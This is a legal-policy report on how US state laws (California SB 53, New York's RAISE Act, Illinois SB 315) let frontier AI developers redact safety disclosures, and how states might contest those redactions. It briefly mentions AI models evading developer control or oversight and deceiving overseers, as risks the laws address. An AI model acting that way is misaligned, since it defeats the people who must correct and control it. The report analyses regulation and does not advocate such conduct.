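# How US states could contest AI developers' redactions in safety disclosures

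## What developers must publish and what they may redact

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws requiring the companies that train them to publish how they assess and limit the worst dangers the models could pose. California's governor signed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on September 29, 2025. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, follows SB 53 almost line by line, and so does much of Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315).

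All three laws also let a developer redact a document, or remove passages before publishing it, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets. The developer decides whether a passage contains a trade secret, and none of the laws sets out a procedure for the state to test that decision.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Redaction removes some of the evidence this arrangement depends on. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that large developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to, but added that not every developer's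 reporting was consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public.

The laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. The laws address "catastrophic risks", which California and Illinois define in the same words. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as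 murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

### The framework and the transparency report

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects. The most important are the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how the company assesses models against those thresholds, and what mitigations it applies depending on the results. The framework must also cover the review of those assessments before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, the use of outside assessors, the response to safety incidents, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must address the risk from the company's internal use of its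 models, including the risk that a model gets around the oversight on it. The remaining subjects, which are more administrative, are outside standards, internal governance, and rules for updating the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Most of the required contents could not plausibly be secret: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and the restrictions on them. Any dispute over redactions in the report would be about the four summaries that only large developers must add. These cover the catastrophic risk assessments the company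 carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps the company took to follow the framework.

A developer may include all this in a larger document such as a system card, the technical account that many companies publish with a new model. It doesn't have to mark which parts the law required.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
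|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Transparency report duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | No separate date, so apparently January 1, 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten | How the developer "approaches" the same ten |
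| Format of the four summaries | No rule | No rule | Machine-readable |

The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives California's starting date; the other two states put theirs in the statutes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted) delays the framework requirement until 2028 but sets no separate date for the transparency report. Read literally, it requires a large developer releasing a model in mid-2027 to summarize the assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have one. This may not matter much in practice, since any developer that California's law covers will already have a framework.

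Only the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* uses the words "in detail". An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that this wording was dropped. A California Assembly committee analysis records amendments that would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold. The enacted law does not expressly require this, only that developers summarize their assessments and the results. A later California Assembly analysis lists "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes to the bill. More than a year after the signing, Ziosi still counts the proper level of detail in a framework among the choices California has to make.

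### The redaction clause

The redaction clause is the same in all three laws, apart from trivial differences in drafting. Under California's version, a developer may redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with another federal or state law.

Each ground for redaction has a proper use. A complete account of how a company guards its model weights would help someone trying to steal them. A write-up of a biological weapons test might contain the instructions that testers were trying to get from the model. Export control law may forbid publishing certain technical facts. The trade secret ground is different in kind because it protects the company's position against its competitors.

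The grounds can also overlap. A method for testing whether a model helps with bioweapons could be both a trade secret and a public safety hazard, and the clause does not bar a developer from claiming both. So even if a state showed that the trade secret claim was baseless, the passage might stay redacted on public safety grounds.

The clause protects only the frontier developer's own trade secrets, but developers also hold secrets that belong to others, such as licensed data or an outside evaluator's test questions. Martinez, writing in the *American University Business Law Review*, suggests that a developer could try to redact these on the ground of complying with other law. She notes, however, that nobody knows what justification would be enough, or how much redaction a confidentiality agreement makes necessary. Because the clause applies to documents a developer publishes, Martinez infers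 that it gives no right to redact the internal risk assessments that developers must send privately to the state.

And the ground is "trade secrets", with no mention of confidential business information in general. The Illinois text gives some support for taking that difference seriously. Where it lets a developer impose security rules on an outside auditor, the stated purpose is to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information". The redaction clause a few paragraphs later has only the first half of that phrase. A lawyer for the state could argue that the legislature knew the difference and gave developers the narrower ground for withholding things from the public. (The counterargument would be that the clause came over almost verbatim from California, so the contrast may just be an accident of copying.)

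The main limit on a developer's redactions, at least on paper, is that they must be "necessary". On a natural reading, a developer can't remove a whole paragraph just because it contains a secret. If the company could protect the secret by removing one number or rewriting a sentence in more general terms, removing the rest was not necessary. But none of the three laws defines the word, and the word doesn't require weighing the public's interest. If a passage is essential to understanding a model's risks and removing it is the only way to keep a trade secret, the clause permits the removal.

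A developer that redacts must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version. Character presumably means the kind of information removed, and justification means which ground for redaction applies and why. For example, a compliant note might explain that the company removed the scoring method of a cyberattack evaluation because competitors could copy it.

A developer must describe its redactions only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit is sensible because a description can give a secret away. If a company has privately reached a capability that its rivals don't know is possible, a note explaining that it has removed the test results for that capability would reveal that it is. But the limit also lets a developer with a weak claim give a thin explanation, on the ground that a fuller one would reveal too much, and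 a reader of the public version can't tell the two situations apart. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), a legal scholar's study of the draft bills, found no specific rules for what counts as a sufficient justification, and the enacted texts don't supply any either.

Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause doesn't specify when the five years start. If they start at publication, as seems likely, a company that published a redacted document in January 2026 could discard the redacted passages in January 2031. The retention rule doesn't by itself give anyone a right to see the material, but it means the original text should still exist for some years if someone disputes the redactions.

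Legislatures had a reason to include a clause like this, because publication destroys a trade secret and a company might then sue the state for taking its property. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes SB 53's trade secret protections as a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of such suits, but concedes that they may undercut some of the law's transparency aims.

### What counts as a trade secret

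SB 53 and SB 315 use the term without defining it, so its meaning has to come from general trade secret law. The details vary between federal law, state law and court-made doctrine, but the core, as Hattingh describes it, comes to this:

- The information is not already public. A method that the company has described in a paper or a blog post fails here, however much the company might now wish it had kept quiet.
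- The company treats it as a secret, for example with security measures and confidentiality obligations. It may still share the information internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, provides for sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees.
- The information is commercially valuable because it is secret, so that the company would lose some advantage if a competitor learned it.

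Information on any subject can qualify, including facts that bear on safety. Algorithms and model weights are the obvious examples in AI, but Hattingh also lists system prompts, computing resources, research ideas, business strategy and knowledge of what does not work.

A company might invent a cheap and reliable way to test whether a model can help build a weapon. The method has all the elements of a trade secret if the company has published nothing about it, only staff with clearance can open the files, and a competitor who learned of it would save the cost of inventing one. Hattingh considers a harder version, in which a competitor could reconstruct the whole procedure from its basic premise alone. The developer might then redact everything about the test and still comply fully with the law, even though an outside researcher would want to judge whether the test is any good.

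A capability threshold is a less obvious candidate for redaction. If a framework gives the score at which a company will treat a model as dangerous, the company could argue that competitors would learn from it what the company measures and what it expects its next model to do. Hattingh notes that the mere fact of pursuing or reaching a capability can be a trade secret. The company's argument looks weaker to an outsider, partly because some developers publish their thresholds. Anthropic, for example, says publicly that it will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress sped up dramatically. Such disclosures make it hard to maintain that thresholds in general have to stay secret, though they don't prove that another company's threshold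 has no commercial value.

Failed experiments can also be valuable as secrets. If a developer spends four months on a technique meant to stop its model from deceiving overseers, and the technique doesn't work, a rival who learned this would save four months. The failure is also among the things the public would most like to know, particularly if other companies are relying on the same technique.

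The definition does limit what companies can claim as a trade secret, mostly by requiring commercial value. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that companies can more easily claim specific details, which a competitor can copy directly, than general descriptions, which reveal less. He discusses a lawsuit that the AI developer xAI brought against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires a "high-level summary" of training data and has no exception for trade secrets. xAI's argument closely follows the elements of the definition. According to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, the company claims that its datasets are valuable because they are not public, and that it uses technical controls to keep them secret. Hattingh accepts that xAI probably has real secrets about how it selects and uses data. He doubts that a summary would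 expose them, because a company can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing its filtering rule. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries under the same law.

The same reasoning should apply to the safety laws, which also ask mostly for summaries and descriptions of an approach. Developers should therefore find it harder to defend a trade secret claim over a summary of test results than over the test itself.

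But a company has to defend a trade secret claim only if somebody challenges it. Companies often learn whether something is legally a trade secret only when they argue the point in court, and until then, as Hattingh observes, they have every incentive to treat anything that might be a trade secret as one. A company may also have other motives for withholding a passage, such as embarrassment over a bad result, and the definition of a trade secret is so broad that the company can usually argue that the passage qualifies.

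### Redaction in a developer's own policy

In November 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that developers were still working out how to protect their trade secrets under the law. Anthropic's policy, in the version effective July 8, 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions to protect sensitive details such as its training methods and the organizations it works with. Anthropic also publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for reducing risk.

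The policy commits the developer to disclosing the existence of each redaction in the public Risk Report. The developer will also "aim to" give a brief justification, but the policy warns that in many cases this will be very high-level. Its list of reasons for redacting is longer than the statutory one. Besides trade secrets, public safety and legal compliance, it includes "other confidential business information", contractual obligations to third parties and the privacy of individuals, and it is expressly not exhaustive.

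Anthropic can redact a document it publishes voluntarily on broader grounds than the statute lists. It describes the policy as a voluntary framework and says it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, though it also says the policy may serve some regulatory requirements. If Anthropic used a Risk Report to satisfy SB 53, the narrower statutory grounds would apply, and a redaction based only on general business confidentiality would be hard to defend.

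The policy calls a report "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. When such a report covers a "highly capable" model, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly, including on whether the redactions are reasonable. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed the automated research threshold described above, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. For a model below that threshold, Anthropic would not need outside review of a significantly redacted report unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's governance, asked for it. Anthropic's executives, board and trust also decide whether a report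 is significantly redacted.

This policy statement shows that Anthropic, a leading developer, expects to redact for commercial reasons and accepts that redactions can leave a safety report impossible to assess. It doesn't show how much Anthropic has removed from any report, let alone what other developers do.

### Redacting a passage and never writing it

The redaction clause applies only when a developer removes a passage it wrote in a document it had to publish. The developer must then describe and justify the redaction, and keep the original text for five years.

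A developer can also withhold information without redacting it, by never writing the passage. Suppose one developer drafts a framework that explains its bioweapons test and names the score that would trigger extra safeguards, then redacts the score. Another writes only that it "uses internal evaluations, informed by experts, to identify models that may require additional safeguards". The public learns about equally little from either, but the first document has a visible gap with a reason attached, and the company has the original on file. The second document looks complete, and the redaction clause doesn't require its author to justify or retain anything. This gives developers a fairly strong incentive to write the second kind of document.

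Whether the second framework complies depends on how much the law demands. Hattingh notes that developers have considerable freedom over what to include and how to frame it. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, goes further in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that a company could meet SB 53 by announcing, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That may be slightly too strong, since the framework still has to address all ten subjects, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what the company does about any of them. Developers have similar freedom in the transparency report, because any summary leaves things out.

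All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A summary could well be misleading if it reported the tests a model passed and omitted the one it failed, though a vague sentence about internal evaluations probably wouldn't be.

New York's requirement that developers disclose "in detail" is the strongest wording against vagueness in the three laws, but it does not take effect until January 2027. From then on, a framework specific enough for California may be too vague for New York. A developer that wants to use one document in every state would have to add specific information about methods and thresholds, which is also the information it can most easily claim as a trade secret.

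## What states can do now, and the proposal for a right to contest redactions

None of the three laws gives any official the job of checking a developer's redactions. An attorney general who suspected that a company was using a trade secret claim to hide a bad test result would have to challenge it with powers meant for other purposes. Until January 2027, only California's attorney general could do so, because the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect.

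### Suing over a document that does not comply

All three laws let the attorney general sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". None of them defines "compliant", but an attorney general could argue that a document with an unnecessary redaction doesn't comply. The developer must publish a framework and a transparency report with certain contents, and it may remove passages only where necessary for one of the listed reasons. If it removed a passage without needing to, the published document lacks something it should have contained.

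The last step of this argument is the weakest, because a framework can contain passages that the law never required. Suppose a company spends three pages on its approach to bioweapons risk and redacts one paragraph that gives its scoring method. Even if the method is not a trade secret, the company could reply that the rest still describes its "approach", so the document complies without that paragraph. The state's best answer is that a clause permitting necessary redactions implicitly forbids unnecessary ones, even in passages the law did not require. A court could accept either reading. The state would have an easier case if the company had redacted a test result, since the transparency report must summarize the results of the company's risk assessments. The case would also be easier in New York, where the framework must describe each subject "in detail".

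The attorney general could also challenge the note that explains the redaction. A company that cites trade secrecy when its real reason is to avoid embarrassment has misdescribed the justification. It may also have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which is a separate violation. But the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect many doubtful claims, because so much information can arguably qualify as a trade secret.

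The laws don't say who has to prove that a redaction was necessary. A plaintiff in a civil suit ordinarily has to prove its case, so an attorney general should expect to bear the burden of persuasion and to lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. The state could respond that the redaction clause is an exception to a duty to publish, and that a company relying on an exception should have to show that it applies, especially when the company holds all the evidence. But another provision of California's SB 53 does assign the burden of proof. If an employee shows that making a protected report contributed to their being punished, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. A developer's lawyer would argue from that provision that the legislature could have written a similar rule for redactions but did not.

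The penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and all three states tie the amount to severity. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million by definition, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The violation is the failure to publish a compliant document, which suggests that a framework with thirty improper redactions counts as one violation. Late amendments to SB 53 reduced California's maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis.

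A more serious limitation is that the state could win and still not get the passage published. The penalty provisions provide for monetary penalties but not for orders to publish. All three laws preserve remedies under existing law, so an attorney general might be able to get such an order under a general statute against unlawful business practices. A company that had lost once might also prefer publishing to being sued again. But if it thought the secret was worth much more than the penalty, it could pay and keep the passage redacted, at least until the next suit.

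California's law lets only the attorney general sue over violations, and the other two laws expressly deny private parties the right to do so. An outside researcher who thinks a redaction is unjustified can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under these laws.

### Obtaining the unredacted text

The attorney general has to know roughly what a passage contains to argue that a company did not need to remove it. The AI laws require the company to keep the original for five years, but they give the state no right to ask for it.

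Attorneys general have investigative powers under older state laws, usually including the power to issue subpoenas, which are formal demands for documents or testimony. The AI laws don't mention subpoenas, but they leave rights and remedies under existing law intact, so there is no obvious reason to think they take this power away. If a state's general subpoena power covers suspected violations of its business laws, the attorney general should be able to subpoena the unredacted framework of a developer suspected of redacting too much. The company can object that the document contains trade secrets, but the usual response is to limit who may read it.

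The redaction clause itself would probably not defeat a subpoena, because a company that hands a document to an investigator is not publishing it.

A subpoena is still a poor substitute for a right of access. The attorney general usually needs some reason to investigate, and the best evidence of an improper redaction is the redacted passage itself, which the state has not seen. A suspiciously thin justification might be enough, or a published result that doesn't fit the company's other statements. The threshold depends on each state's general law, and a developer could contest the subpoena in court while its model stayed on the market. If the state sued first, it could demand the passage in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but it would have to draft its complaint without having read the passage.

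Confidentiality is another difficulty. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's public records law: reports of safety incidents, assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models, and reports from employees. The list omits unredacted frameworks and transparency reports, presumably because the law does not provide for the state to receive them. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap. General exemptions for trade secrets or investigative files may well cover these documents, but a company willing to show the state its unredacted text would want to be sure of that first.

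Even if all of this goes well and the state reads the passage, it still has no procedure for deciding whether the trade secret claim is valid, and no authority under the AI laws to publish the text if the claim is invalid.

### New York's rulemaking power

New York could use rulemaking, an option the other two states lack. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, to administer the RAISE Act. From January 1, 2027, the office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). It may also "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

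By contrast, SB 53 authorizes California's Office of Emergency Services to make regulations only to recognize federal standards for reporting safety incidents. The Illinois law doesn't give that state's emergency management agency a general rulemaking power either.

The part of a challenge procedure that section 1429 could most easily support is a rule about the notes that accompany redactions. The act already requires developers to describe the character and justification of each redaction, so a rule could require them to say which passage they removed, on what ground, and why a narrower redaction would not have worked. Such a rule looks like ordinary implementation of that vague duty.

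The office could probably also require developers to send it their unredacted frameworks. Section 1429 refers to the transmission of frameworks but doesn't specify whether the office may insist on unredacted copies. Since the redaction clause covers only what a developer publishes, the office could argue that it doesn't apply to a private filing. A developer would answer that New York's original act expressly gave officials access to unredacted text, and that the legislature then removed that right. The office would reply that the legislature replaced a fixed right of access with discretion to require access. That argument seems respectable, but a cautious agency might not want to test it in its first year.

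A rule letting the office itself decide trade secret claims and order publication would be much harder to base on section 1429. The act entitles developers to make necessary redactions, and no rule can remove that right. A rule could set out how the office determines what is necessary, but the act leaves enforcement of the publication duties to the attorney general. It lets the office hold hearings and impose penalties only in connection with a separate filing, in which large developers disclose their owners and contact details. A developer could fairly argue that the legislature would have said so if it had wanted the office to judge redactions too.

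The safer design would therefore have the office review a claim, hear the company, and state its view. If the company refused to publish, the office could refer the matter to the attorney general, who would sue over a noncompliant document. The court would still decide, but the attorney general would have the original text and a reasoned finding from the agency that administers the law.

Developers might also argue that the word "consider" lets the office think about new requirements but not impose them. This is a strange reading, since an agency doesn't need statutory authority to think about new requirements. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster reads the provision as allowing the office to impose such requirements, and describes the rulemaking power as broad.

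The office would have some practical advantages as a reviewer. Large developers must pay proportionate shares of its operating costs, so it would not need money from the general state budget to hire technical staff. Each large developer must also name three contacts, the first of whom receives the office's inquiries. Even without a new rule, the office could ask that person why a passage is missing, though the act doesn't explicitly require a useful answer.

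### Auditors in Illinois and California

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days to comply. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains both the publication duties and the redaction clause. Auditors are entitled to access everything they reasonably need, expressly including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

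In Illinois, an outside auditor will be able to compare the redacted and unredacted texts. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, describe any material deviation, and recommend improvements. An auditor could report the unnecessary redaction of test results as a material deviation.

It is less clear whether auditors will look for unjustified redactions. They have to examine everything from risk thresholds to internal governance, and the act doesn't require them to rule on individual redactions. A few unjustified ones might not prevent substantial compliance. Hattingh discussed earlier bills in Illinois and Michigan with a similar audit requirement, and doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to resolve ambiguous trade secret claims, which takes evidence and legal argument. The enacted law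 bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the law requires competence in auditing and frontier model safety without mentioning trade secret law.

State officials also see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. Even if officials ask for access to the report, the developer may make the redactions that the act allows in published documents. A developer could therefore redact its auditor's criticism of its redactions, as long as it claimed one of the grounds in the act.

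However, the act exempts from Illinois's freedom of information law any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general, along with the auditor's working papers. The legislature evidently thought that the state might obtain these documents, even though the act never requires a developer to hand them over. The exemption helps an attorney general who wants to subpoena the full report, because it removes one confidentiality objection and suggests that the legislature did not mean to keep the report from the state in every case. It doesn't create a right of access, though. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

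California added two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026, but neither changes the rules on developers' redactions. Senate Bill 813, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with recognized expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. The law also lets these organizations redact the annual reports on their methods that they send to the state, under a clause copied almost word for word from SB 53.

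The copied clause is broader than SB 53's in two ways. It applies to documents that the organization "provides" to the agency and the legislature, while SB 53's applies only to documents a developer publishes. It also protects "trade secrets" without limiting them to the organization's own, so an organization might use it to protect the secrets of a developer it had assessed.

The other law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and sets standards for their independence. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) doesn't mention a duty on developers to commission audits or a review of their redactions. The two laws may eventually give California qualified people who could examine disputed passages, but they don't give anyone the authority to do so.

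### Reports from employees

The employees who ran the test or wrote the passage are best placed to recognize a bad redaction. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53 itself. So if an unnecessary redaction makes a document noncompliant, an employee may report it even when no disaster is expected. The company can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent this.

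Such a report could give the attorney general grounds to investigate a passage that nobody outside the company has read. If a safety engineer said that the blacked-out paragraph in a transparency report describes a failed evaluation, and that the company had already presented the method at a conference, the attorney general would have a reason to investigate and a good part of the case.

To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation, but an engineer may know that a result is embarrassing without knowing whether it is legally a trade secret. In-house lawyers and communications staff, who may know more about why the company redacted something, will often fall outside the protected group, though SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for them. Reporting a redacted passage also does not make it public. Employee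 reports are exempt from the public records law, and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies only after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets.

Illinois has similar protections and also lets employees report to its emergency management agency. New York's act has none, as Morrison Foerster notes in comparing it with SB 53.

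### What New York removed from its law

New York came closer than the other states to giving its officials a way to examine redactions. The legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The text she signed, preserved in the AI law database AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a "safety and security protocol", roughly equivalent to a frontier AI framework. Developers had to publish a redacted copy and, on request, give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". A company could therefore use a trade secret claim to withhold a passage from the public but generally not from the state.

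| | New York's original act | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State access to the unredacted document | On request | No provision |
| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests | No provision |
| Court remedies besides penalties | Injunctions and declarations | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
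| Definition of "trade secret" | Yes | No |
| Note explaining each redaction | No provision | Required |
| Rulemaking by a state office | No provision | Yes |

With these powers, the attorney general could have read the unredacted protocol and, if a redaction seemed unjustified, asked a court to declare it unlawful or order the company to publish the passage. The original act set out no procedure for challenging redactions, and Hattingh criticized the bill for not specifying what the government could do with an unredacted protocol. Even so, access to the protocol and the power to seek injunctions would have supplied much of what an attorney general now lacks.

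The governor's signing memo, reproduced in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, called the agreed changes "certain clarifications". It mentioned standardized criteria for frameworks, incident reporting and the new office, but not the state's loss of access. SB 53, the model for the replacement, never had an access clause, so New York's clause may have disappeared only because the state adopted another state's text. That would weaken a developer's argument that the legislature deliberately rejected state access, though courts often give weight to a deletion without asking how it came about.

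The amendment improved the law in one respect, by requiring developers to describe and justify their redactions. The original act let them redact passages without explanation.

### Hattingh's proposal

Hattingh published his proposal in *Lawfare* on September 15, 2025, two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. It addressed bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois, none of which had become law. He objected that the bills gave the state no way to test a trade secret claim, so in practice the law would treat developers' redactions as "presumptively valid".

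A legal presumption normally holds until somebody rebuts it. The bills Hattingh described gave officials no express procedure for rebutting a developer's claim, so the developer would usually have the final say and would face no consequences for a bad claim.

In every state except California, the bills he studied at least let officials ask for the unredacted document. The laws New York and Illinois later adopted do not, so on this point they are weaker than the bills he criticized. Illinois kept its audits and New York gained rulemaking power, but none of the laws enacted in the three states contains the procedure he recommended.

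That procedure has four steps:

1. The developer submits its redactions to the attorney general, with a justification for each claim.
2. The attorney general evaluates the claims against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general wants to challenge a claim, the developer gets a hearing and can propose another way of disclosing what the public needs to know.
4. The developer's document is released in its updated form.

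The first step would strengthen the state's position the most. An attorney general would no longer need a tip or a subpoena to find out what a company had removed, because the company would have to provide the removed text. The company would also have to give its reasons in writing to an official who can read the passage, so it could no longer say that a proper explanation would reveal the secret. Companies would probably drop some weak claims before anyone challenged them.

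The third step makes a compromise possible. A developer might show that its scoring method is a trade secret but agree to publish the score, or to replace a redacted paragraph with a general description of the test. Under the current laws, the only formal dispute is a penalty suit over whether the document complied, so the parties have no particular occasion to negotiate a better text.

Hattingh deliberately leaves several choices to the legislature. It could make the procedure more or less deferential to companies by lowering or raising the burden of justifying a redaction. It could also require the attorney general to review every claim, or leave review to the attorney general's discretion. Mandatory review would catch bad redactions that nobody had complained about, and the workload might be manageable because the laws require the most revealing disclosures from only a few very large companies.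 Discretionary review would take less work, but a busy attorney general's office with no AI specialists might never review any claims, and developers would soon notice if it didn't.

The legislature would also have to choose who reviews the redactions. Hattingh's example uses the attorney general, but he says an independent administrative body could do it instead. The attorney general already enforces the laws and can go straight to court. But an official who might later sue the company may not be a neutral judge of its redactions, and an agency with technical staff would be better at telling whether a competitor could learn anything from a passage.

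Hattingh's outline leaves out details that a statute would need. It sets no deadlines, and a transparency report is most useful when the model comes out, so a year-long review could end after most people had moved on to the model's successor. It also leaves open whether the company could appeal to a court before the state released the passage. That chance to appeal is essential because publication can't be undone. Nor does it cover how the attorney general should protect the submitted secrets, or what happens when a developer also claims that publishing a passage would endanger national security. These are gaps in a short proposal more than objections to it, and other fields of regulation have had to fill the same ones. Hattingh notes that companies commonly have to defend secrecy claims against a possible state challenge, for instance under federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several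 states' rules on fracking.

A more basic objection is that the procedure would make redaction more burdensome, giving developers more reason not to write sensitive passages at all. A right to contest redactions would therefore work best alongside a duty like New York's to disclose enough detail.

He also considers the procedure less important than the other half of his proposal, a public-interest exception under which some safety information would have to be published even if it were a valid trade secret. He thinks each half needs the other to some extent, because without a way to contest redactions, companies would decide for themselves whether the exception applied and might seldom find that it did.

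New York could try to introduce the first two steps, and perhaps the hearing, by rule under section 1429. The attorney general would then go to court if a developer refused to publish. California and Illinois would almost certainly need a new statute to create a procedure that binds developers.

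## How environmental and medicines regulators test secrecy claims

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals at their sites to emergency planners, fire departments and the public. A chemical's name can reveal a product's recipe, so the act lets a company withhold the name. But the company must justify its secrecy claim to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which can reject the claim.

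EPA also reviews secrecy claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews them in clinical trial reports. Under all three procedures, the regulator can read what the company wants to withhold and decides for itself whether the claim is valid, but the state AI laws provide for neither step.

### Petitions to reveal a chemical's name

Section 322 of the 1986 act, part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, lets a company withhold only the "specific chemical identity", meaning the name and anything else that pins down the exact substance. The company must put the chemical's generic class in its place, so a plant's neighbors might read "aromatic hydrocarbon" instead of the name. To keep the name back, the company has to show four things:

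- It has told nobody outside government and its own staff except people who agreed to keep the secret, and it takes reasonable measures to protect the information and will go on doing so.
- No other federal or state law requires the information to be public.
- Disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position.
- Competitors could not readily discover the chemical by reverse engineering, for example by analyzing the product.

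EPA's regulations, *Trade Secrecy Claims for Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Information* (1988), turn these points into a form. The company must describe its security measures, list the government bodies it has told, and say what it uses the chemical for. It must explain why competitors would value knowing that use, how they could deduce it from the chemical's name, and what harm would follow. It must also disclose any patent or publication that already links the company to the chemical, and describe what affects the cost of identifying the chemical by laboratory analysis. An owner, operator or senior manager signs the form. EPA calls the answers a substantiation and asks for specific facts wherever they apply.

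The answers can contain secrets, so a company files a full copy with EPA and prepares a second copy without the confidential parts, which goes to state and local authorities and is open to the public. EPA may publish anything the company fails to mark as confidential. An AI developer that had to file two copies like this could still keep its public version vague, but it would have to give the regulator a real reason.

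The regulations require EPA to rule on a claim only when someone files a petition, though it can also start a review itself. EPA treats the withheld name as confidential until it decides otherwise. Anyone may petition, and the petition needs only the petitioner's contact details, the company's name and address, and a copy of the filing that shows which name is missing. The petitioner doesn't have to argue that the claim looks doubtful, which would be hard without seeing the name.

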